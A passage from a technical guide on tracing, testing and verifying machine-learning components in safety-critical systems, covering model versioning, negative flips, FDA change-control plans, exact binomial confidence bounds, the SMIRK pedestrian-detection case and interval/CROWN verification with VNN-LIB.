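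The team should keep the weights file and not rely on repeating RUN-212 to recreate it. Even with the same seeds and settings, parallel processors can add numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences that result can grow into different weights.

Aravantinos and Diehl recommend linking data to its sources, including the calibration of the sensors. If the team learns that one of its cameras was badly calibrated for a month, engineers can use these links to trace the camera's images to TRD-14, RUN-212 and the two models, and then look up which cars have the file e27a…. An assessor can work in the other direction by calculating the hash of the file in a car and looking for evidence records that mention it. If there are none, the model has no documented tests.

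### Why the deployed model needs its own entry

EASA's separate tests for the trained and converted models account for changes made during conversion. Besides storing numbers with fewer digits, engineers may remove unused nodes and connections or replace variables with fixed numbers, as Agogino and colleagues describe.

Small changes matter most for borderline cases. Suppose the detector reports a sign when its score is at least 0.500. The trained model gives a distant sign in rain a score of 0.503, but the deployed model stores numbers less precisely and gives it 0.498, so the detector misses the sign. With enough such cases, a model that missed 1.9% of signs in rain could miss 2.1% after conversion and fail MR-27.

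Conversion can also introduce errors without changing the weights. Many training programs use dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Aravantinos and Diehl note that training and use usually share the same code, with a switch between the two modes. If someone leaves dropout on, the deployed network can give different answers to the same image.

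Separate evidence records help engineers find such faults. If ER-339 records a pass and ER-340 records a fail, they should check the conversion first. If both record a fail, the problem is probably in the data or the training.

### What practitioners find hard

In the interviews that Habibullah and colleagues published in 2023, seven of the 19 participants raised traceability, in four of the seven group sessions. Participants found that machine learning made familiar problems worse. When a car missed a performance target, it was hard to tell which module was responsible, partly because modules that work separately can behave strangely together. They also had more to link, including data sets, models and driving scenarios. One participant wanted to know exactly which data had trained each model and to be able to show the public, but described full traceability as something the company was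 still aiming for.

Computers can automatically record every link in the table except the one between MR-27 and DR-8. The participants struggled here, as they did with the precision of labels. One attributed the difficulty to the enormous range of possible inputs. Another could measure the sharpness of an image objectively but found no simple relationship between sharpness and the model's performance.

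Likewise, nobody can calculate that a 2% limit on missed signs requires 20,000 images. The team could support that figure by training on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 images of signs in rain and recording the share of signs missed each time. The justification for the link would then cite those results.

The interviews took place between December 2021 and April 2022, so practice may have changed since. Habibullah and colleagues recruited participants through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts. A participant who didn't mention traceability may still have had trouble with it.

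Some evidence from conventional software suggests that trace links are worth the effort. In an experiment that Mäder summarises in the collection by Antoniol and colleagues, 71 people changed existing programs, with trace links for half of the tasks. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. Those links led to code that people could read, so the benefit may be smaller when a link leads to half a million images.

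### When an item changes

A link becomes suspect when an item at either end changes. It may still be correct, but somebody has to check it. Changing the pump's warning time makes only a few links suspect, and the verdicts for the rest of its software usually remain valid.

Retraining the detector gives it new weights and a new hash. Existing verdicts apply to the old model, so they all become suspect, including those for conditions that nobody meant to change. The team should keep the old evidence records, which remain valid for the old model, and create new ones for the new model.

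In the same collection, Kokaly describes two ways to reduce this kind of reviewing in car software. Engineers can link to smaller parts of the system, and they can note on each link which changes matter, so that renaming a component doesn't trigger a review. Neither helps much with the weights, but both can help with the items around the model, as different changes affect different links:

| Change | What becomes suspect | What to repeat |
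|---|---|---|
| The team adds rain images and retrains | The data set's links to its data requirements; every verdict on the model | Data checks; all tests of the trained and deployed models |
| The team uses new conversion software on the same weights | Every verdict on the deployed model | All tests of the deployed model |
| The team changes the labelling rule for half-hidden signs | The rule's links to both data sets; verdicts that depend on the affected labels | Labelling and scoring; training too, if its labels change |
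| The team tightens MR-27 from 2% to 1% | The links from MR-27 to its parent, data requirement and evidence | Comparison with the new threshold, perhaps with more test data |
| The team finds training images in the test set | Every verdict from that test set | The same tests on a clean set |

Kokaly also points out that her method can't handle additions to a system automatically, because a new item has no links yet. For example, if the team adds images of a new kind of road sign but forgets to write a requirement for it, following links won't reveal the omission.

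After retraining, the team also has to repeat the system tests that depend on the model's output and check any assumptions that engineers based on the old model's errors. For instance, the numerical derivation for the lane detector depends on how long errors last, and a new model could make the same number of errors but in longer sequences. A monitor's limits may also need adjusting if engineers set them using the old model's scores.

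Replaying recorded images takes few resources, so it makes sense for testers to do this first and move on to test tracks and public roads only if the model passes. They don't need to repeat a test of the brakes alone, since its result doesn't depend on the model.

### Better on average but newly wrong

A retrained model can make fewer errors overall and still fail cases that the old model handled correctly. Researchers call these cases negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

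Two copies of the same image classifier, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, each classified 78.3% of the images correctly, but their predictions differed on 10.4%. If the differences were evenly split, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images and correct errors on another 5.2%. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a much more accurate one still introduced new errors on 3% of the images.

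Overall accuracy can't show whether a new model version fails on cases the old one handled, because the change in accuracy is the share of cases fixed minus the share newly broken. Suppose the old stop-sign detector misses 150 of 10,000 signs and the new one misses 120. The new model may detect 30 signs that the old one missed and miss no others, or it may detect 110 that the old one missed and miss 80 that the old one detected. If those 80 signs all have low sun behind them, the update has introduced a systematic failure even though overall accuracy has improved.

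Engineers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the new model's output close to the old model's, especially on examples that the old model got right. When the old and new models were two training runs of the same type of network, the penalty reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate stayed at about 30%. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many weights. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) blended the weights of the old and new models, which reduced negative flips without losing the gain in accuracy or slowing the model down.

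*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that these methods, by protecting the categories a classifier already knows, can make it worse at learning new ones.

None of these methods eliminates negative flips, and they are hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that would show which of a language model's correct answers an update would break, and found none that worked universally. The safest course is therefore to rerun the old test cases.

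To compare model versions, each evidence record has to include the result for every test case as well as the total. The team can then write a separate requirement for updates, for example that a new version may miss no more than 0.3% of the signs the old version found. Scattered new misses may be acceptable within that limit, but the team should investigate if they cluster under one condition.

Many teams also keep a list of images that earlier versions got wrong and that every new version must handle correctly. Developers will naturally add these images to the training data. The list can then show that a repair still works, but it is no longer independent evidence of how the model performs on new images.

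### Setting the criteria before the model changes

A manufacturer that plans to retrain a model can agree on the tests with its regulator in advance. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

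FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their impact. The guidance isn't binding. Once a plan is authorised, however, a change needs a new application if it isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

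FDA suggests that the plan include a table linking each planned change to methods for managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing the update, which serves as a small requirements trace. Suppose the maker of the syringe pump has replaced the alarm function with a trained model and plans to retrain it for a new brand of syringe. The plan could require the alarm to sound in time for 99% of the new syringes and to perform no worse with the old ones.

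If the retrained model reaches only 98.5%, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. The maker can't lower the threshold to 98.5%, because changing the plan generally requires a new application. A disappointing result is not a good reason to repeat the test, but FDA allows another test if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan, for example a broken test computer.

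FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new model with both the original and the most recent version. Comparing it only with the most recent one could hide a gradual decline. If each update is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the last, four updates could lower a success rate from 98% to 96% even though each one passed. Both comparisons can miss negative flips, so the pump's maker should add a limit on those to its plan.

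Repeated updates also make the test data less useful. Developers learn something about a test set each time a model passes or fails. By adjusting the model and retesting, they can gradually fit it to the test set without seeing any of the cases. FDA expects manufacturers to keep test data separate from development and, if they plan to use the same data several times, to explain how they will prevent such fitting.

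A plan can allow different updates for different hospitals, based on local conditions or patients. Two pumps that left the factory with the same model could then contain different weights. Each would need its own deployed-model entry and evidence records, because passing a test at one hospital does not show that the other hospital's model would pass.

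## Deciding pass or fail from test results

An evidence record states whether one version of a model meets one requirement. The tester can tell this directly from the syringe pump's test, because the software either sets the alarm flag or doesn't. Testing a trained model produces a score on a limited number of cases, and the tester must judge from it how the model will do on untested cases.

The lane detector's ML-SR002 requires a recall above 0.910, a figure derived from the car's failure budget. Suppose testers show the detector 1,000 lane markings and it finds 920. Its measured recall of 0.920 is above the threshold, but the requirement applies to recall across all the markings the car will encounter on the road, not just the 1,000 tested.

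### Why a score above the threshold is not yet a pass

The detector always gives the same answer to the same image, so its score varies by chance only because the test images are chosen at random. Another random sample of 1,000 images would include more or fewer hard ones. A detector with a true recall of 0.905 would score 0.910 or higher in about 32% of such tests, so a team that only compared scores with thresholds would often accept it.

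A better approach is to calculate how likely a result at least this good would be if the model only just failed to meet the requirement. A detector with a true recall of exactly 0.910 finds at least 920 of 1,000 markings about 15% of the time, so 920 hits is weak evidence that a detector's true recall is above 0.910. The same detector would find at least 940 in fewer than one in 1,000 tests, so 940 hits is strong evidence.

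One-sided confidence bounds quantify this reasoning. The 95% lower bound is the lowest true recall still plausible after the test. If the true recall were any lower, a score this good or better would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the highest plausible true recall, above which a score this poor or worse would occur less than 5% of the time.

### Three possible verdicts

The testers compare both bounds with the threshold:

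- The requirement passes if the lower bound is at or above the threshold.
- It fails if the upper bound is below the threshold.
- Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

For a required recall of 0.910 and 1,000 markings, the rule works out as follows:

| Markings found | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 940 | 0.926 | 0.952 | Pass |
| 920 | 0.904 | 0.934 | Inconclusive |
| 880 | 0.862 | 0.897 | Fail |

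The detector needs at least 926 hits to pass, and it fails with 894 or fewer. When a requirement limits errors instead, the model passes if the upper bound on its error rate is within the limit and fails if the lower bound is above it.

Under this rule, a model that falls short of the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. If an agent must succeed 85% of the time, 45 successes in 50 runs give an inconclusive verdict, and 90 in 100 are still not enough to pass.

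A team responds differently to a fail and an inconclusive verdict. After a fail it has to change the model or the system around it, but after an inconclusive verdict it may only need more data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the old version of an agent in both cases but logging them separately, because the difference matters to whoever develops the next version. (Formal proofs can be inconclusive too, for other reasons.)

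If the detector kept finding 92% of markings, about 2,300 cases would be enough to pass. But the team can't keep adding images and recalculating until the result changes, because each new check gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. The team can instead plan two checks from the start and use 97.5% confidence bounds for each, which keeps the total chance of a false pass within 5%.

### Calculating the bounds

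Clopper and Pearson published the standard exact method in 1934. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of hits in n independent cases. For k hits, the lower bound L and the upper bound U are the solutions of

Σ C(n,i) Lⁱ (1−L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = k to n

Σ C(n,i) Uⁱ (1−U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The first sum is the chance of k or more hits if the true recall is L, and the second is the chance of k or fewer if it is U. If the model gets every case right, U is 1.

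A spreadsheet can solve these equations. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the equivalent formula using the beta distribution, which spreadsheets include. For 940 hits, `BETA.INV(0.05, 940, 61)` returns 0.926. The paper's formula is for a two-sided interval and puts 2.5% on each side, whereas a one-sided bound uses the full 5%.

Approximate methods can understate the uncertainty in a test result. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual textbook margin of error for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. That margin shrinks to zero when a model makes no errors, so a perfect score on ten cases would seem to prove that the model never fails.

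The Wilson interval is a better approximation, but *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) rejects it for a safety guarantee because it can fall short of its stated confidence, especially for rates near 0 or 1. Safety requirements usually concern such rates. With a limit of 0.5% errors, for example, a model would pass under the Wilson method after 539 cases without an error. A model with an error rate of exactly 0.5% has a 6.7% chance of making no errors in 539 cases, which is more than the 5% the team intended to allow.

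Other methods are too strict. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems for regulators with Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a margin of √(ln(20)/2n) from the score at 95% confidence. For 940 hits in 1,000, the margin is 0.039 and the lower bound is 0.901, so a clear pass becomes inconclusive. The paper acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) compared the two bounds and found the exact one significantly tighter than Hoeffding's for high and low rates. When each answer is either right or wrong, there is little reason to use anything but the exact method.

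### How many cases to test

The smallest useful test is one in which the model makes no errors. If its true error rate is p, it has a probability of (1−p)ⁿ of getting n cases right in a row. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1−p)

For a limit of 0.5% errors, n is 597.6, so the team needs 598 cases. For small error rates, n is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

A plan that allows no errors will often reject good models. The table shows three plans for the same 0.5% limit, with the chance that each would pass a model with a true error rate of only 0.1%:

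| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that the better model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before testing, because switching from the first plan to the second after seeing an error is an extra look at the data. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses the exact binomial calculation to predict the chance of certification before testing.

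Models closer to the limit need far more cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for planning such tests:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1−p)) + z₂√(p₀(1−p₀)))² / (p−p₀)²

Here p₀ is the permitted error rate and p is the rate the team expects. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the team is willing to reject a good model or accept a bad one, and both are 1.645 if it accepts a 5% risk of each. For a permitted error rate of 0.5% and an expected rate of 0.25%, the formula gives about 6,300 cases, more than ten times the minimum.

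### Why testing cannot show the top-level target

The lane-centring example starts from a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. By the same calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving without failure, or about 34,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years. If the team retrained the model during that time, it would have to start the test again.

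Testing alone therefore can't show that the car meets its top-level target. Simulation can supply more hours, but they count only to the extent that the simulator produces the failures that real roads would. Tests can check lower-level requirements, such as those on recall or the length of a run of errors, and the assumptions that connect them to the target. The rest of the case depends on the written justifications in the trace. If one of those is wrong, as several were in the lane-detection study, the car can miss its target by a wide margin even if the model passes every test.

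### Frames from the same clip

The binomial calculation assumes independent cases, but teams often test on video, where errors tend to persist from frame to frame. Statisticians correct for this by working out how many independent cases the frames are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames in each clip, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same clip. The correlation is 0 if results from the same clip are no more alike than results from different clips, and 1 if the detector always gets either every frame in a clip right or every frame wrong.

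Suppose a test has 10,000 frames, in 100 clips of 100 frames each, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the frames are equivalent to about 200 independent cases. If the detector finds the marking in 94% of the frames, a tester who treats the frames as independent will calculate a lower bound of 0.936 and record a pass, because the bound is above the 0.910 threshold. With about 200 cases, the lower bound is roughly 0.904, which is below the threshold, so the result is inconclusive.

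Filming the same clips at twice the frame rate would add 10,000 frames but only about one independent case, while filming another 100 clips would double the evidence. The testers have to estimate ρ from their own results and may also need to allow for similarities between clips filmed on the same road or the same afternoon.

Another solution is to count each clip as one case, which passes if the detector never loses the marking for too long. This is simpler and often closer to what matters for safety, but the requirement must then state its limit per clip or per encounter.

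### Judging many slices

Suppose a team tests the detector on twenty slices, such as rain and low sun, using separate images and 95% bounds for each. If the detector is just short of the threshold in every slice, it has a 5% chance of passing each one. The chance that it passes at least one is up to

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A single false pass matters if the team acts on the slices individually, for example by letting the car steer itself only in conditions where the detector passed. The car would then steer itself in conditions it can't handle. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among all the slices. With twenty slices, each gets 0.25%, so the team uses 99.75% bounds. For a limit of 0.5% errors, the smallest test grows from 598 cases per slice to 1,196.

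If the team releases the detector only when all twenty slices pass, it doesn't need this correction. A detector with one bad slice would be released only if it passed that slice by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. But this rule also rejects good detectors. A detector with a 90% chance of passing each slice has only a 12% chance of passing all twenty. It needs a 99.5% chance in each slice to have a 90% chance overall, which requires larger test sets or a bigger margin over the threshold.

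Slices defined after seeing the errors need separate treatment, because anyone who sorts a few dozen missed markings by enough attributes will find a group that looks bad by chance. Such a group may also reflect a real systematic failure, so the team should take it seriously and test new images of that condition to find out.

### Reusing a test set or moving a threshold

The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data to be separate from the data used for learning. This separation isn't enough if developers keep retesting on the same set. If a team tests ten versions of a detector on the same 1,000 markings, and all ten are just short of the requirement, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. The 95% bound no longer holds for a version the team picked because it did well on that test set.

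If the team knows in advance how many versions it will try, it can use stricter bounds. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* calculates them jointly for every candidate update and every requirement, so that the chance of accepting any unsuitable candidate stays within the chosen limit. For ten versions and one requirement, 99.5% bounds would be enough. This works only if the developers learn nothing about a failed version except that it failed. If they see which markings it missed, they can fix those in particular, and the test set is no longer a fair sample of markings the model hasn't seen. The team then needs a new test set.

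If the team lowers the acceptance threshold from 0.910 to 0.900 after the test, the detector with 920 hits passes, because the lower bound on its recall is 0.904. That bound is still valid, but the new threshold has no connection to the safety target. Lowering the threshold changes the requirement, so it needs the same approval as any other requirement change.

The detector also has an internal threshold, the score above which it reports a marking. If developers lower this threshold after the test, the detector will find more of the test markings, but the old bound no longer applies because they have used the test set to tune the model. The bound also no longer applies if someone removes images they consider unfair from the test set after the model gets them wrong.

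### Whether the test cases match real use

Even a correctly calculated bound covers only the luck of the draw. Wiesbrock, who works on obstacle detection for driverless trains, shows this with a program that tells cats from dogs. Its developer promises 90% accuracy in Germany. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and two testers each choose 1,000 photographs:

| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
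|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Tester 2 | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Actual proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Using confidence bounds doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the first tester's lower bound of 0.926 is a clear pass and the second tester's upper bound of 0.878 is a clear fail.

Either tester can correct the result by weighting cats and dogs by their real proportions, and both then get 90.7%. Wiesbrock points out that this also changes the statistical significance. The first tester has only 100 dogs, so the margin on the weighted result is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a representative set of 1,000 photographs.

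Wiesbrock proposes describing the whole operational design domain with a probability for each combination of conditions, and drawing test cases from that description. Each condition should be narrow enough that the model's failure rate is about the same for every case within it. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly achievable in full, but reports experiments in which even rough probability estimates worked much better than choosing combinations systematically.

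EASA expects test results to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. A test set built for this purpose contains a far larger share of rare combinations than a car or aircraft would meet. It is good for finding systematic failures, but its overall score doesn't estimate the failure rate in service. To estimate that rate, a team needs either a second test set that follows real frequencies or trustworthy weights that adjust the first set's results to match them.

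A representative average can also hide an unacceptable result for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is allowed to miss a person on the tracks at a rate of at most 10⁻⁸. It misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and the system meets the limit, although it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people. The requirement has to apply to each group separately, with enough test cases for each.

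Some teams add an allowance for doubts about their data. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) considers a cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The exact method gives a lower bound of 94.9%. The paper's own calculation gives almost no uncertainty because the sample is large, so the paper adds more to reflect limited knowledge of the data set's quality. The size of this allowance is a judgment, but recording it at least lets an assessor challenge it.

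### What the MLEAP project found

EASA's objectives call for representative data and guarantees about performance on new inputs. The agency commissioned a two-year project to find out how applicants could meet these objectives. The final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers tests of methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA (2024) used the project's early findings in Concept Paper Issue 02.

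The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but no tool it tried could isolate even a few of them. All the methods needed careful interpretation by experts. The consortium found a trade-off between matching real-world frequencies and including enough rare cases for the model to learn them. It recommends specifying the data in advance from the ODD, then correcting the data set based on the trained model's errors.

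For moderately sized networks, some generalisation bounds were precise enough to give confidence that test performance would persist. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive, and some measures based on the size of a network's weights moved in the wrong direction. The remaining option for a large vision model is the one EASA suggests, a bound calculated from test results, such as the exact binomial bound. This bound depends entirely on how well the test set matches real use, and the consortium found no adequate tool for that.

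The MLEAP Consortium also questioned what an accuracy of, for example, 95% means unless someone examines how the 5% of errors are distributed. The threshold can be unclear too. The slides for the consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) give the required accuracy of the aircraft-damage detector as about 90% in one place and more than 95% in another, so a detector with 93% accuracy would meet one target and miss the other.

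### SMIRK: a published set of thresholds and results

Few developers publish their requirements together with the test results. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues did so in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They followed the AMLAS method. SMIRK has a camera-based detector and a "safety cage", a second network that rejects objects unlike the training data so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone, for example.

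The testing had several strengths. Engineers who had taken no part in developing the model ran the final tests, on data that the developers hadn't used. The developers had already set the detector's internal threshold with other images. The results below are for the detector and safety cage together:

| ID | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SYS-PER-REQ1 | Identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93% | 94.4% |
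| SYS-PER-REQ2 | Miss no more than 7% within 50 m | 3.2% |
| SYS-PER-REQ3 | No more than 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.015% |
| SYS-PER-REQ4 | In 99% of five-image sequences, miss a pedestrian within 80 m at most once | 97.7% |
| SYS-PER-REQ5 | Locate pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| SYS-PER-REQ6 | Process at least 10 images per second | Slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds |

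SMIRK fails SYS-PER-REQ4 as the requirement is worded, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all of its requirements. The requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, and the observed figure is 2.3%. The results table instead applies a limit of 3%, which SMIRK meets.

The accuracy in SYS-PER-REQ1 is also an odd measure, because the testers divided the number of correctly detected pedestrians by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. SMIRK's recall within 80 metres was 98.0%. The 93% threshold came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, so it isn't clear what a pass implies for safety with either measure.

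Borg and colleagues report single percentages without confidence bounds. The 208,884 test images are heavily clustered because they came from 1,888 simulated runs, about 110 images per run. This clustering doesn't change the verdict for SYS-PER-REQ1, because the lower confidence bound stays above 0.93 even if each run counts as one case. A more serious limitation is that the test images contain only three simulated people (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker), so even a large number of images provides little evidence of how SMIRK would perform with anyone else.

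The results per slice are more revealing than the totals:

| Slice | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74 of 67,569 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 54 of 67,609 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 4,126 of 67,534 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Anyone at the edge of the image | 165 of 1,031 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness at the edge of the image in their log of erroneous behaviour, and called children the most troublesome slice. But 4,035 of the 4,329 misses of the child were at distances over 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply. Nearly all the misses of the construction worker were within 50 metres. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in about 9% of images at that range, which is above the 7% limit in SYS-PER-REQ2, even though the overall figure was 3.2%.

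This looks like a systematic failure of the safety cage, since the detector alone almost never missed the worker. The people in the development data wore casual or business clothes, so the cage may have rejected the worker because his work clothes were unfamiliar. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the scenario, so one wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking at all.

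Testing the whole system didn't reveal the problem. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, although it still hit the pedestrian in two that began at close range. Only four scenarios involved the construction worker. Even if those were a random sample, four successes would rule out only failure rates above 53%.

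## Reporting formal verification of a neural network

Even a large test leaves most of a network's possible inputs untried. Formal verification can cover every input in a stated set. To use it, engineers rewrite the requirement as a property, which specifies a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must satisfy for every input in the set.

*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that diagnoses medical images and must not return a diagnosis when the image quality is outside the ODD. A network gives each image a blur score, and the service withholds its diagnosis if the score is above 0.35. Nobody can prove the requirement as written, because it doesn't define poor quality mathematically. The provable version covers a set of blurred images and every image made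 by changing each of their pixels by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. It requires the blur score to stay above 0.35 for all of these images.

A proof of this kind allows no exceptions, so it suits requirements worded with "always" or "never". A requirement that limits missed signs to 2% needs the statistical methods used for tests.

### A proof by hand

Suppose the maker of the syringe pump replaces its alarm function with a tiny trained network. The inputs are the remaining volume v, in units of 10 ml, and the flow rate r, in units of 100 ml per hour, so the syringe runs out in 6v/r minutes. The network has two hidden neurons:

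h₁ = max(0, 3r − v)

h₂ = max(0, v + r)

score = h₁ − h₂

The alarm sounds when the score is above zero. The network passes both cases in TST-31. Its score is 1 for 10 ml at 150 ml per hour and −1 for 20 ml at the same rate.

Interval bounds are the simplest way to prove something about a whole set of inputs. Engineers work out the lowest and highest values each neuron can take, then use those to bound the next layer. For instance, the lowest value of 3r − v comes from the lowest flow rate and the highest volume. The table applies this method to two sets of inputs. In both, the syringe has at most four minutes left, so the alarm must always sound.

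| Quantity | 8–10 ml at 150–160 ml per hour | 0–10 ml at 150–300 ml per hour |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.0 |
| r | 1.5 to 1.6 | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| h₁ | 3.5 to 4.0 | 3.5 to 9.0 |
| h₂ | 2.3 to 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.0 |
| Score according to the bounds | 0.9 to 1.7 | −0.5 to 7.5 |
| True range of the score | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.0 to 6.0 |
| Outcome | Proved | Undecided |

For the smaller set, the lower bound of 0.9 proves that the alarm always sounds. For the larger set, the lower bound is −0.5, although the true score never falls below 1. The score could reach −0.5 only if the flow rate were 150 ml per hour in the first neuron and 300 in the second. Interval bounds allow this because they don't account for both neurons receiving the same flow rate. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simpler example. A network that adds x to −x always outputs 0, but for inputs between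 0 and 1 its interval bounds are −1 and 1.

One remedy is to split the set. For flow rates from 150 to 225 ml per hour, the lower bound on the score is 0.25, and from 225 to 300 it is 1.75. Both are positive, so the alarm sounds throughout the larger set too. Verification tools automate this method, called branch and bound, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

### How CROWN tightens the bounds

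*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. In the larger set, both sums inside the pump's neurons are always positive, so replacing negative values with zero has no effect. The score is therefore (3r − v) − (v + r) = 2r − 2v. Its lowest value is 1, at 10 ml and 150 ml per hour, which proves the property without any splitting.

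Most networks also have neurons whose sum can be positive or negative. CROWN encloses the output of such a neuron between two straight lines. If the sum ranges from l = −1 to u = 3, the output is 0 at one end and 3 at the other. The upper line joins those two points, with a slope of u/(u − l) = 0.75. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1. The verification tool in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) uses a slope of u/(u − l) for both lines.

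CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its lines, until only a linear formula in the inputs remains, whose lowest value is easy to find. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Reluplex, an exact method of the time, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. CROWN's bounds are looser than the exact answer because a neuron's output usually lies between its two lines.

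Its successor, α,β-CROWN, searches for the lower slopes that give the best final bound. If that bound isn't tight enough, it splits the problem into one case where a neuron's sum is positive and another where it is negative. The neuron's output is linear in each case, so the enclosure adds no error for that neuron.

### Writing the property in VNN-LIB

Most verification tools read properties in a format called VNN-LIB and networks in a file format called ONNX. After a line stating the VNN-LIB version, the query for the pump's larger set looks like this:

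```
(declare-network pump
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 1.5))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 3.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] 0.0))
```

The first four assertions define the input set. The last one describes a violation of the property (a score of zero or less), because the tool looks for an input that makes all the assertions true. If it finds one, the query is satisfiable ("sat") and the input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat") and the property holds. The report should explain these terms, because a reader could easily take "unsatisfiable" for a failure.

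*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the format a precise mathematical meaning. A query must now state the type of number the network uses. `float32` means that the network calculates with 32-bit floating-point numbers. With `real`, the tool may assume exact arithmetic, and the engineer accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

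Roy and colleagues chose not to have queries name a particular model file, so that engineers could reuse them after exporting a model again. The evidence record therefore needs the hashes of both the query file and the model file to show which model an archived query was about. Roy and colleagues add that records should include the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which teams sometimes omit.

### From outcomes to verdicts

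A verification run can end in several ways:

| Outcome | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Pass for the stated input set | Check that the set covers the requirement |
| Counterexample that the deployed model reproduces | Fail | Change the model, or the property if it was wrong |
| Unknown: the bounds are too loose | Inconclusive | Split the set or use a tighter method |
| Out of time or memory, or a crash | Inconclusive | Allow more time or try another tool |

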